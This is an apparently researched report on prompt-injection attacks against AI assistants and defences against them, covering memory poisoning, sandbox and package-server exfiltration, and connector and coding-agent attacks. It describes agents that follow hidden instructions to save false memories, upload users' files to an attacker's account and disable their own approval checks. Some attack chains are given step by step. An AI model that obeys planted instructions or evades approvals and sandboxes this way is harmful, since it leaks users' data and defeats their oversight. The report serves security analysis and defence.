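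Waiting before running the prompt helps least when people click a link because they want the prompt to run. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that combined a useful request, usually to summarise a page, with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which free tools made easy to add. The companies were real businesses seeking publicity. By contrast, Microsoft knows of no malicious use of SearchLeak, and Varonis has seen none of CoSnitch.

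A reader who has just clicked "Summarize" will probably press send without studying the end of the prompt. Microsoft could not reproduce some of the effects it had seen, and success varied between assistants, so the 50 prompts are attempts that may not all have worked. Even so, they are better evidence of how people use prefilled prompt links in practice than any of the researchers' demonstrations.

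Another option is to limit what a prompt from a link can do. Luz suggests that an assistant ask for explicit approval before using any tools on the first prompt. A looser version would let the assistant read the public page that the user wants summarised, but block its access to email, past conversations and memory. The "Summarize" button would still work, but without the advertising. SearchLeak needs a different limit, because a company search page has to be able to read company email. Microsoft could treat the text in the link only as search terms and list the matching messages, without letting the model follow any instructions in it.

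Limits on a link's prompt would have to last as long as its text remains in the conversation, because the text can affect later responses as well as the first. In Oasis Security's demonstration on Claude Desktop, the link's prompt asked for a harmless picture made of text characters. It also told Claude that any program it wrote later should include a hidden connection to the attacker's computer. Nothing suspicious happened until the user asked for a program and approved saving it.

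## Memory in ChatGPT and other assistants

With memory, a vegetarian who often asks an assistant for recipes has to mention their diet only once. A prompt from a link can influence the assistant for as long as the conversation lasts, but text that gets into its memory can have an effect for much longer, so an attacker who can write to that memory may need to reach the victim only once.

### How an assistant remembers

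The model retains nothing when a conversation ends. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes how ChatGPT kept information between conversations in 2024. OpenAI had given the model a tool for writing notes. If a user typed "Please remember that I like cookies", the model passed a short note to the tool, ChatGPT's software stored it, and the words "Memory updated" appeared above the reply. In each new conversation, the software added the stored notes to the end of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

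Models generally give the system prompt more weight than the text of a web page. A sentence from a web page that is saved as a memory therefore moves from the least trusted part of the model's input to one of the most trusted. The record of its source also tends to be lost. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored memory came from.

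An assistant can save things the user didn't ask it to save. Its developers may have told it to note anything relevant. It may also summarise a long conversation to save space, and the summary can include outside text from that conversation. Some agents save a completed task as a procedure to reuse, including any steps an attacker inserted.

ChatGPT's memory now relies less on explicit requests. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that since April 2025 a background process has used past chats to identify what is worth knowing about the user, and a 2026 redesign made this process the basis of the whole memory feature. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can now also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

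An ordinary prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends. In O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, a threat analyst explains that a planted memory may come up weeks later in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. Suppose an email tricks an assistant into forwarding an invoice to a stranger. Without memory, only that invoice leaks. If the assistant also records that the user likes invoices forwarded to that address, it may send the stranger every later invoice.

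### SpAIware

Johann Rehberger, who had already found image leaks in several chatbots, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after it launched. By May 2024 he had shown that a Google document, an uploaded picture and a web page could each make ChatGPT save false memories. ChatGPT saved every item on a list he had written in the document. Web pages were harder, because ChatGPT at first refused to save anything after browsing. Rehberger found ways around the refusal and concluded that OpenAI had made the model less likely to use the memory tool after browsing but had not blocked the tool in software. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security flaw.

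Rehberger then looked for a way to get data out. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes what he found in ChatGPT's Mac app. When the victim asked ChatGPT to look at a web page, hidden text on the page made it save a memory. This memory told ChatGPT to include an invisible image from Rehberger's server in every answer, with the user's words in the image's address. Each new conversation started with that instruction in place, so the app kept requesting the image and sending his server both what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied.

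The web version of ChatGPT would have blocked the image, because OpenAI had added a check on addresses in December 2023. But the check ran in the app on the user's device, so OpenAI had to build it into each new app separately, and it released the Mac app without the check. OpenAI had also added memory in the meantime, so the leak exposed all later conversations instead of just one.

OpenAI fixed the image leak in the Mac app in September 2024, but web pages and documents could still cause ChatGPT to save memories. One likely reason is that the leak had a known and fairly clean fix, which OpenAI had already applied elsewhere. Memory writing is harder to restrict, because a user who uploads a CV may well want ChatGPT to remember what is in it. OpenAI had also decided that false memories were not a security problem. Attackers could still plant instructions that would become useful again as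 soon as somebody found another way to send data out.

### ZombieAgent

Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, found one in September 2025. By then ChatGPT had connectors for Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub and other services, and OpenAI had added several restrictions. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as received, which stopped it from adding stolen data to the end. It would not open an attacker's address stored in memory. A chat that had used a connector could no longer use memory.

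The last rule was a sensible way to stop a hostile email from planting a memory, but a chat could still read memory first and then use a connector. Files that a user shared in the chat could also still add memories.

In Babo's attack, the victim gave ChatGPT such a file, and ChatGPT saved two rules to its memory. The first was to open an email with a particular subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save anything sensitive the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT read the attacker's email before answering any question. The email supplied a set of ready-made web addresses that ChatGPT could use to spell out the stolen data, so the memory did not need to contain one.

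This arrangement gave the attacker more than SpAIware did. The second rule built up a store of secrets for later theft. The attacker could presumably also change the instructions by sending another email with the same subject line, without getting the victim to open a second file.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December and that Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. After the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the address was in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat. This rule is much like OpenAI's crawler check for links in general.

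OpenAI again blocked the route by which data left ChatGPT. That was worth doing, but Radware had also demonstrated harm that didn't depend on data leaving. In one test, Radware altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice. A rule about links can't prevent that, and Radware does not mention any change to what a shared file can write into memory. Other assistants have had similar problems. For example, CoSnitch planted memories in Microsoft's Copilot in much the same way.

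### Companies that ask to be remembered

SpAIware and ZombieAgent were demonstrations by researchers. The first good evidence that outsiders were trying to plant memories in real users' assistants came from companies' marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had found 50 such prompts in links sent by email. The prompts, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, asked assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. The companies came from 14 industries.

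Some of the requests were modest, such as asking the assistant to keep a website in mind for future citations. A financial blog asked to be remembered as the "go-to source" on cryptocurrency, and a health service asked to be remembered for its expertise. The most aggressive prompts contained whole paragraphs of advertising for the assistant to save. One prompt came from a security company. The free tools for adding the buttons included a package called CiteMET, and their makers advertised them as a "growth hack" for getting into AI answers.

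Microsoft tested the method with a made-up website and found the site listed in an assistant's memory as a trusted source. It doesn't report how many people clicked the real buttons, how many memories their assistants saved, or whether those memories changed any recommendations. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multi-million contract on biased advice is hypothetical. The 50 prompts are probably an undercount, since the sample would not include a button that nobody emailed.

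The technique plausibly worked sometimes, because the assistant treats a link's prompt as the user's own, and the memory feature is meant to save what users ask it to remember. A controlled study from May 2026 also found that commercial messages were among the easiest kinds of false memory to plant. But a note calling one company trustworthy may have little effect when an assistant compares ten of them.

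Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that shows people advertising they never agreed to. It also raises a risk the companies may not have intended. Many of their websites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too.

### How often planted memories work

The May 2026 study, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), added text to real documents, such as news articles, legal filings and computer code, that was meant to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. The study tested 700 combinations of document and false memory on six models. In 500 of them, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should talk. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as where to upload files.

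A planted false memory does harm only if the assistant saves it, recalls it in a later conversation and then acts on it. The researchers measured these three steps separately. The table gives results for assistants that write their own memories with a tool, as ChatGPT did. The last column covers only later tasks that were related to the false memory and in which the assistant had recalled it.

| Model | Saved false preferences and beliefs | Saved false instructions about actions | Acted on a recalled instruction |
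|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

A separate program chose which memories to use. It picked the false memory at least 90% of the time when the later question was related to it, and between 3% and 18% of the time when the question was unrelated. With all three steps combined, false preferences and beliefs affected 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and false instructions affected 3% to 66% of related tasks. For unrelated ones, the success rate never exceeded 5%.

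These results are for a strong attack, in which Pulipaka and colleagues had one model write the hidden text and another criticise it over many rounds until it worked reliably. A simpler attack, which put the false memory in a fake user review, worked 4% of the time on GPT-5.5, never on Claude, and 79% of the time on DeepSeek. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 succeeded on each. Because they had picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, this confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed there.

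The product around the model strongly affected how much it saved to memory. GPT-5.5 saved almost everything when the researchers presented documents and memory the way ChatGPT does, and much less when they copied the setups of Claude or Gemini. Claude resisted most false instructions about actions even in the more permissive setups, which suggests that its training also helped.

Better instructions to the model also helped, but unevenly. Refined warnings against saving memories from documents brought the attack's success rate for false preferences and beliefs close to zero on most models. When the attack could adapt to the warnings, its success rate on Kimi rose from 6% to 65%.

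### Asking before saving

The most obvious defence is for the assistant to ask the user before it saves anything. In 2024 ChatGPT told users about a new memory only after saving it, so a user who overlooked the small label would not notice the attack.

Asking users to approve every memory would be tiresome. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 95%, in 7,051 memory updates. At that rate, users would have to approve about 20 or more harmless notes for each one they had requested, and most would probably stop reading them.

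Rehberger suggested a narrower rule that stops the assistant from using its tools automatically once a conversation contains outside material. For memory, the assistant would ask the user before saving only if it had already read a web page, file or email. This would have interrupted both SpAIware and ZombieAgent just before the memory was saved. It would catch the "Summarize" buttons only if the product also treated a prompt from a link as outside material.

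The request for permission would need to appear in a separate box with its own button. Dash, Ge and colleagues describe attacks that trigger when the user says something like "yes" in the conversation and treat that as permission. ChatGPT's newer memory also reviews many old chats in the background, where there is no natural moment to ask.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes asking for approval later, when the assistant is about to act. An assistant could save a note about where to send backups, but could not send any there until the user approved it or two independent trusted sources confirmed it. Users would get far fewer questions, each about a specific action. This is suited to preventing file theft and invoice forwarding, but does little about biased recommendations, where the assistant takes no action for the user to approve.

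### Labelling where a memory came from

A product could also record whether each memory came from the user, a web page, a file or another program, and trust some sources less. *MemPoison* (2026) provides some support for this. It tested ten agents and found that memories from tools and other agents corrupted answers more often than memories from users.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested how much such labels help when the planted memories are false statements. For example, if a user has 20 Spotify playlists, the planted memory records 15. It contains no instruction, so a program that screens text for suspicious commands has nothing to detect. Karunanidhi's screening software caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test but none of the 360 false memories. Those memories made up 1.2% of the store, yet the assistant's accuracy on questions about the user fell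 from 85% to 30%.

The software then scored each memory on how closely it matched the question and added points if the source was trusted. With the original settings, the extra points could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false memories were worded to resemble the likely questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the labels made no measurable difference.

Giving the labels more weight raised accuracy to 70% in a test where most outside material was harmless. But when the correct answer came from an outside source, the software never retrieved it, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi found no setting that worked in both situations, and suggests limiting how many retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources, an idea nobody has tested yet.

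Labels can also be wrong or irrelevant. A memory planted through a "Summarize" button would probably be labeled "user", since the request arrived as the user's prompt. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that cryptographic signatures prove which component wrote a memory but not that its contents are true. If an attacker takes over a plugin that has permission to write memories, the false memories it writes will have valid signatures.

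Labels seem more useful for deciding how an assistant may use a memory than for deciding whether to believe it. An assistant could remember a restaurant's opening hours from a web page and still refuse to follow standing instructions from any web page.

### Letting memories expire

An expiry date would limit how long a planted memory could do damage. The best evidence on how a planted memory's influence changes over time comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted one malicious instruction in the result of a tool call and followed it through up to 60 later tasks, using five different memory systems.

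In four of the systems, the instruction had less effect as the tasks went on. In the fifth, Letta, it continued to affect about 15% of later tasks, probably because Letta always keeps part of its memory in the model's context, much as ChatGPT did in 2024. The instruction also had less effect when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, affecting at most 5% of later tasks in any system and none in Letta. But in one system, Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

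Memories fade too slowly by themselves, so a fixed time limit would help, but it would have to cover copies as well. Yang and colleagues found that after an agent had followed a malicious instruction, all five systems sometimes wrote it into new memories, which could remain after the original expired.

A time limit on all memories would be a nuisance, because people don't want an assistant to forget an allergy after three months. ChatGPT now revises some memories as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. This keeps memories accurate but won't remove a false preference, because preferences have no end date. A short time limit on only the memories from outside sources would inconvenience users less, if the source labels were correct.

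### Letting users inspect the store

Both Rehberger and Microsoft advise people to review their assistant's memories and delete any they don't recognise. *What should AI forget?* (2026) objects that this leaves users to notice each unwanted memory and fix it themselves. A planted entry may also look ordinary. Someone who reads that they consider a certain website a good source on personal finance may assume they once said so.

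The list may also be incomplete. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some details. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave invented personal histories to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, then questioned the assistants in new conversations. On average, the memories visible to users contained about 20% less personal information than the assistants had stored.

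ChatGPT now also has a "Sources" list, which can appear below an answer and show which memories, past chats or files contributed to it. A user who wonders why ChatGPT keeps recommending the same company can check the list right then, which is more practical than reading through every stored memory. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that influenced the answer.

A bad memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. If the user deletes only the memory, ChatGPT may consult the chat again. OpenAI tells users to delete both, along with any file or connected app that contains the same information. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could, all five assistants still revealed some of the invented details.

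## File uploads and code sandboxes

The ZombieAgent attack planted rules in ChatGPT's memory through a file the victim had shared with it. People often give assistants files from other people, such as job applicants or strangers on a forum, and those files can contain hidden instructions. Radware points out that an attacker can send the same file to as many people as possible and wait for someone to upload it. In August 2026, Lahav showed that a malicious document could give an attacker live control of a Copilot chat, letting them send prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next.

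A program in an assistant's sandbox that can send files to a website can also send the user's files to an attacker. ReLeak's code and saved-document attacks on Copilot were broadly similar. Developers therefore restrict what a sandbox can contact, but researchers still got data out of Claude and ChatGPT through services that the developers had deliberately left accessible.

### The sites Claude's sandbox could reach

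In September 2025 Anthropic added a feature that lets Claude create and edit files by running code in a sandbox. Such code often depends on packages, which are ready-made software downloaded from public collections. To allow these downloads, the default network setting, "Package managers only", let the sandbox contact a short list of sites, including GitHub. The first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API, which other people's programs use to access Claude.

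Network access was on by default for individual Pro and Max subscribers and off for Team and Enterprise customers, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data*.

Anthropic knew the feature was risky. According to aggregoctt's *Claude’s new AI file creation feature ships with deep security risks*, at launch the company turned off public sharing of Pro and Max conversations that used the feature, kept Enterprise users' sandboxes separate and limited how long tasks could run. It also warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending a user's data to "malicious third parties", and advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

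### Uploading to the attacker's account

Johann Rehberger noticed Anthropic's API on the list and wondered whether an attacker could use it to send data to themselves. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the attack he built in October 2025. The attack used the part of the API that lets developers upload files for Claude to work with. The API key included with each upload determines whose account the file goes into.

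1. The user asks Claude to summarise a document from the attacker, which contains instructions for Claude.
2. Claude follows them, looks up the user's most recent conversation and saves it as a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude then runs a short program that uploads the file to Anthropic, using an API key that the attacker put in the document.
4. The sandbox allows the request because Anthropic's API is on the list. Anthropic's server sees a valid key and stores the file in the attacker's account.
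5. The attacker opens their own list of files and reads the conversation.

Claude refused many versions of the instructions before Rehberger found one that worked reliably. An attacker could then upload several files of up to 30 megabytes each. EchoLeak, by comparison, sent data out in an image address, which can usually hold only a few thousand characters.

In this attack, the data never had to leave Anthropic's systems, because the attacker was also a customer. Unlike EchoLeak and SearchLeak, it needed no permitted service to forward the data, so looking for services that forward requests would have missed this route. OpenAI's rule of loading only addresses that are already public would not stop it either, since everyone uploads to the same public address and the stolen data is in the file.

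### Anthropic's response and Claude Cowork

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On 30 October it confirmed that such data theft was in scope and said the report had been closed because of a mistake in its process.

The "model safety" label, which OpenAI had also given to Rehberger's report on false memories, can lead a company to fix the wrong thing. Further training might make Claude refuse more of these documents, but Embrace The Red argued that the sandbox should block Claude from communicating with any account but the user's own.

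The weakness was still unfixed in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that can use folders on the user's computer. Two days later, security researchers showed that Cowork had the same weakness, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates an attack in which a user connects Cowork to a folder of property documents and uploads a Word file of the sort people share online. The file looks like a "skill", a set of written instructions for how Claude should do a particular job, but it also contains hidden text. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Cowork uploads the largest file it can find to the attacker's account without ever asking for approval. In the test, this file was a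 loan estimate that included partial Social Security numbers.

An ordinary document would have worked too, but skills are especially hard to defend against because a user who uploads one wants Claude to follow its instructions. A product can't tell the model to ignore them, as it could with instructions in a CV.

This demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, PromptArmor got the stronger Opus 4.5 to upload customer records after a user gave it a malicious software setup guide. Opus 4.5 had been the hardest model to fool in the public competition described earlier. A better model makes this theft rarer, but the sandbox did not block the upload once an attack succeeded.

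PromptArmor also found that when Claude tried to read a text file named as a PDF, it returned an error for every later message in that conversation. The researchers suspect that an attacker could use this to disable a chat, but did not demonstrate it.

Anthropic advised Cowork's users not to give it access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that the company was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Simon Willison that it was unfair to expect people who don't program to spot a prompt injection. That seems right, since the upload in the demonstration was a line of code inside a collapsed box that the user had to open to see it.

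Anthropic also said that it was updating the virtual machine in which Cowork runs code, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. It is unclear whether the update closed this exfiltration route. Cowork still had a domain allowlist in the summer, when another team found a way to override it, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). Anthropic did not consider the override a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. The allowlist doesn't show that the route was still open, since Anthropic could have kept the list and added a check on accounts.

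### ChatGPT's shared package server

ChatGPT runs code in containers, a kind of sandbox, with no direct internet access. The security company Check Point nevertheless found a hidden route from a container to the public internet (Check Point Research, *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, 2026). A malicious prompt could use the route to leak messages and uploaded files. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and there is no evidence that anyone had abused it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

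Check Point's next finding, published in September, didn't depend on internet access. The containers still needed packages, so OpenAI ran an internal server that stored copies of them. Containers from different accounts couldn't contact one another, but they all used this server.

Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, explains that the containers' credentials allowed them to attach short pieces of text, called properties, to a stored package and read any that were already there, as well as download packages. A program in one account's container could therefore leave a message on a package, and a program in another account's container could read it moments later. The researchers split longer messages into pieces.

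An attacker could use the server to send commands and collect the results, but the victim's ChatGPT first needed an instruction to look there. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver it. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, continue a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else had set up) with the instruction in its configuration. The attacker needed a ChatGPT account, but not the victim's password or a separate server to receive the data.

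The victim then only had to send an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it as usual and, in the same turn, fetched the attacker's command from the package server, carried it out and left the result on the server. In Check Point's test, the command was to retrieve email from the victim's connected Gmail account. The only visible sign was a label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. An attacker could presumably have left new commands later, as with ZombieAgent's emails.

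The channel had closed by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the server involved. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports Check Point's warning that other AI products may have the same design. Any replacement could have the same problem if it let containers write to something that other accounts can read.

According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point also claims that it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that both cases originated in the same shared internal service. If so, the server mattered well beyond this demonstration, but medianet gives no details that would help judge the connection.

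### Whose account receives the data?

Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted which servers a sandbox could contact, but neither had adequately restricted whose data it could reach on those servers or who could receive its data there. Checking the domain works reasonably well when everything at that address belongs to one trusted party, but not for a service with millions of customers, because some of them may be attackers.

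Microsoft's OneDrive can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who tricks an assistant into leaking one can download the file from Microsoft, as Willison (2026) notes. ChatGPT gave each user a separate container, but all the custom GPTs they used shared it, so a GPT made by a stranger could read or overwrite files from the user's private GPTs. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024, according to Embrace The Red.

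Rehberger proposed the most direct remedy for Claude, which is to let the sandbox upload files only to its user's account. A checkpoint could enforce this by replacing the key in every request from the sandbox to Anthropic with the user's own. A hidden instruction could still make Claude upload a file, but the file would go to the victim's account, where the attacker couldn't read it.

The checkpoint would need to decrypt each request, because the key is in the encrypted part and a domain filter can't read it. It could also interfere with legitimate work, such as a programmer having Claude test an app with their employer's key. Anthropic could let users register extra keys in their settings, as long as Claude couldn't add one itself. Or it could remove its API from the default list, which would be simpler and would affect only people whose code needs to call Claude from the sandbox.

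Account binding is harder for the other sites on the list because Anthropic can tell which Anthropic account belongs to a user, but may not know which GitHub account does. Embrace The Red thought it quite possible that other permitted sites allowed similar attacks, but did not test them. Since the list exists to let Claude install packages, the sandbox could allow downloads from those sites and block uploads. Users who want Claude to publish code to GitHub would then have to connect their own account separately.

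The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT's package server. A container that only installs packages doesn't need to write on them, so read-only credentials would have blocked both the attacker's commands and the victim's replies. Users would have lost nothing. A read-only server might still leak a little information, for instance if one container could tell which packages another had recently requested, but stealing a mailbox that way would be much slower.

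OpenAI could also separate customers who share a system by giving each account its own area on the server. Containers could then write anything without other customers seeing it. The packages could stay in a shared read-only store, with only the writable notes kept separate, to avoid storing a full copy of every package for each account. Divya recommends both strict separation and minimal permissions, which makes sense because an engineer may later loosen one of them by mistake.

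These measures would not have stopped ChatGPT from opening the victim's Gmail. eSecurity Planet suggests turning on ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. If that includes reading mail, the victim in Check Point's test would have had a fair chance of noticing the attack, because ChatGPT would have asked to open Gmail after a question unrelated to email. But someone who had just asked for a summary of their inbox would probably have approved the request.

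## Tool calls and connected services

Check Point's test attack could read the victim's email because the victim had connected Gmail to ChatGPT. If an attacker's text reaches the model, the attacker can try to use any service the user has connected, even if the connector has no flaw.

### From a request to an action

Suppose a programmer has connected an assistant to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and asks it to look at the bug reports for one of their projects.

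1. The assistant's software asks the connector for a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a definition of the inputs it needs.
2. The software passes the list to the model along with the user's request.
3. The model uses the descriptions to pick a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the name of the project.
4. The connector runs the tool through the user's GitHub account, so it can reach whatever the user has let it reach.
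5. The software gives the resulting bug reports to the model, which either answers or calls another tool.

The user writes one sentence, and the model chooses which tool calls to make. GitHub receives a valid request from the user's account and can't easily tell whether the user wanted it or a stranger's bug report prompted it.

Such tools are commonly added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026). Because MCP is a shared standard, a company can build one connector for its service and offer it to any assistant that supports the protocol. According to the MCP project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), users routinely combine tools from several connectors in one session, and a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available. For example, a tool that searches email is much more dangerous when the assistant can also use one that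 posts on a public website.

### GitHub's public issues and private repositories

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two security researchers attacked a test account that used GitHub's official connector. The account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone on GitHub can report a problem with a public repository by filing an "issue", and the researchers filed one containing instructions.

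The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the project's open issues. Claude read the planted issue, followed its instructions to read the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public project. Anyone could read the pull request, which contained details of the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

Every tool worked as GitHub had designed it. The attack did not use a bug in the connector, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the connector alone. Willison pointed out, in a post with the same title as Invariant's, that this one connector met all three conditions for data theft. The data never had to leave GitHub, so blocking outside images or unfamiliar websites would not have helped.

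Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped the theft but would hinder programmers whose work spans several repositories. A narrower rule would let the agent read whatever it needs but stop it from writing to a public repository after it has read a private one. Invariant Labs sells software for enforcing rules like these. Users can get some of the same protection by giving the connector an access key that covers only the repositories they need for the task, though they have to change the key when the task changes.

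That August, GitHub (2025) added a free safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This should stop an agent from publishing many kinds of password or key, but it would probably have missed the salary and the move to South America, which look like ordinary text.

### How Rovo reached the web with web search off

Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks a company's tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which stores its documents. In June 2025 Willison described an Atlassian connector that could read private data and issues submitted by the public, and could post public replies. He recommended that a person confirm any reply an attacker might see.

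Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, could leak data without a public reply. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide to organising tickets and asks Rovo to organise theirs. Following hidden instructions in the guide, Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the end of an attacker's web address, and opens the address without asking for approval. A user who returns to the chat later sees sensible suggestions for their tickets and no trace of the theft.

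Administrators can turn off web search for a whole organisation, but the attack still worked with it off, because the setting removed Rovo's tool for searching the web and left its tool for opening pages.

An administrator could easily take "no web search" to mean "no contact with the web". The Hacker News (2026) checked Atlassian's page about the setting and found nothing on whether it covers addresses that Rovo writes itself. Atlassian may have had a good reason to keep the page-opening tool, since people without web search may still want Rovo to read a page they have linked to, but that only requires Rovo to open the exact address the user supplied. PromptArmor traces the leak to the lack of any check on addresses that Rovo wrote itself.

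PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026, received a case number, followed up twice and published on 5 August. Three days later, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. Atlassian had fixed the RovoBlast link flaw on 8 July, but neither company's report makes clear whether that fix affected uploaded files. The web-search finding comes only from PromptArmor, and neither report describes an attack on a real organisation.

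Rovo is on by default for Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise customers. Administrators can block it for individual apps, but on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's chat and search remain available as long as any one of those apps has Rovo enabled.

### Coding agents that could avoid asking

Coding agents often have more powerful tools than a GitHub or Jira connector because they can edit files and run commands on the programmer's own computer. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used agents and found 15 security issues. By combining issues, the researchers could, without the user's approval, run any command on the user's computer through five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on it through four. They withheld the products' names because the vendors were still dealing with the reports.

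In one demonstration, an agent leaked an API key through a diagram. The agent could turn a short text description into a flowchart, and a shape in the flowchart could contain a picture from the web. The user had the agent fetch a project's issues, one of which contained hidden instructions. Following these instructions, the agent read a settings file outside the project folder, found an API key and wrote a diagram with a picture whose address included the key. When the product drew the diagram, it requested the picture from that address, which leaked the key. The product asked for approval before many tool calls, but it didn't ask before drawing the diagram because that was not a tool call.

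Image leaks in chatbots had been publicly known for about two years by then. A developer who had blocked ordinary pictures could still have overlooked diagrams, because few people would expect a flowchart to contact a website.

Other agents had approval systems that the attacker could get around. One kept its approval setting in a project file that it was free to edit, so hidden text on a web page made it turn approvals off and then run a command. Another relied on the model to mark which commands needed approval, and the attacker instructed the model to mark them as safe. One agent let each code editor extension, or add-on, decide whether its tools needed approval, and seven of the ten most-installed extensions with tools never required it.

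Vendors declined to fix some of the problems Lee and colleagues reported. They considered them intended behaviour, largely because the user triggers the attack by having the agent read something. But the triggering actions, such as searching the web or downloading a project, are a normal part of programming.

### IDEsaster and old editor features

Even an agent with few tools of its own can cause trouble through the editor it runs in. In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, named after the integrated development environment (IDE), the software programmers write code in. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws over six months, and that 24 of them had CVE numbers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro.dev, GitHub Copilot, Zed.dev, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

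One group of flaws involved checking files for mistakes. Many editors can compare a data file with a schema, a description of what the file should contain. The file can give a web address for its schema, and the editor downloads the schema automatically. This is harmless when a programmer has chosen the address. But hidden instructions can make an agent read a secret and save a file whose schema address points to the attacker's site and contains the secret. The editor then sends the secret to that site when it tries to download the schema. Six products had this flaw, including Claude Code, for which Anthropic issued a security warning.

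Another group of attacks used the settings that tell an editor where to find helper programs. If an agent changes one of these settings to point to an attacker's program, the editor runs that program instead. The attack works only if the agent can save files without asking the user, which the affected tools allowed by default inside the project folder.

Marzouk told The Hacker News that makers of AI editors regard such features as safe "because they've been there for years". That view was reasonable when only the user could change a setting.

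Real attackers have abused a similar feature without an AI agent. Datadog Security Labs describes a campaign called Contagious Interview, in which a project came with a file of automatic tasks for Microsoft's VS Code editor. The tasks ran malicious scripts as soon as the victim opened the project and marked it as trusted. If an agent could write such a file into a project the victim already trusted, the attackers might not need to get the victim to open and trust theirs.

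### When approval prompts appear

The usual defence against unwanted tool calls is to ask the user first. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't require this, so each product decides when to ask.

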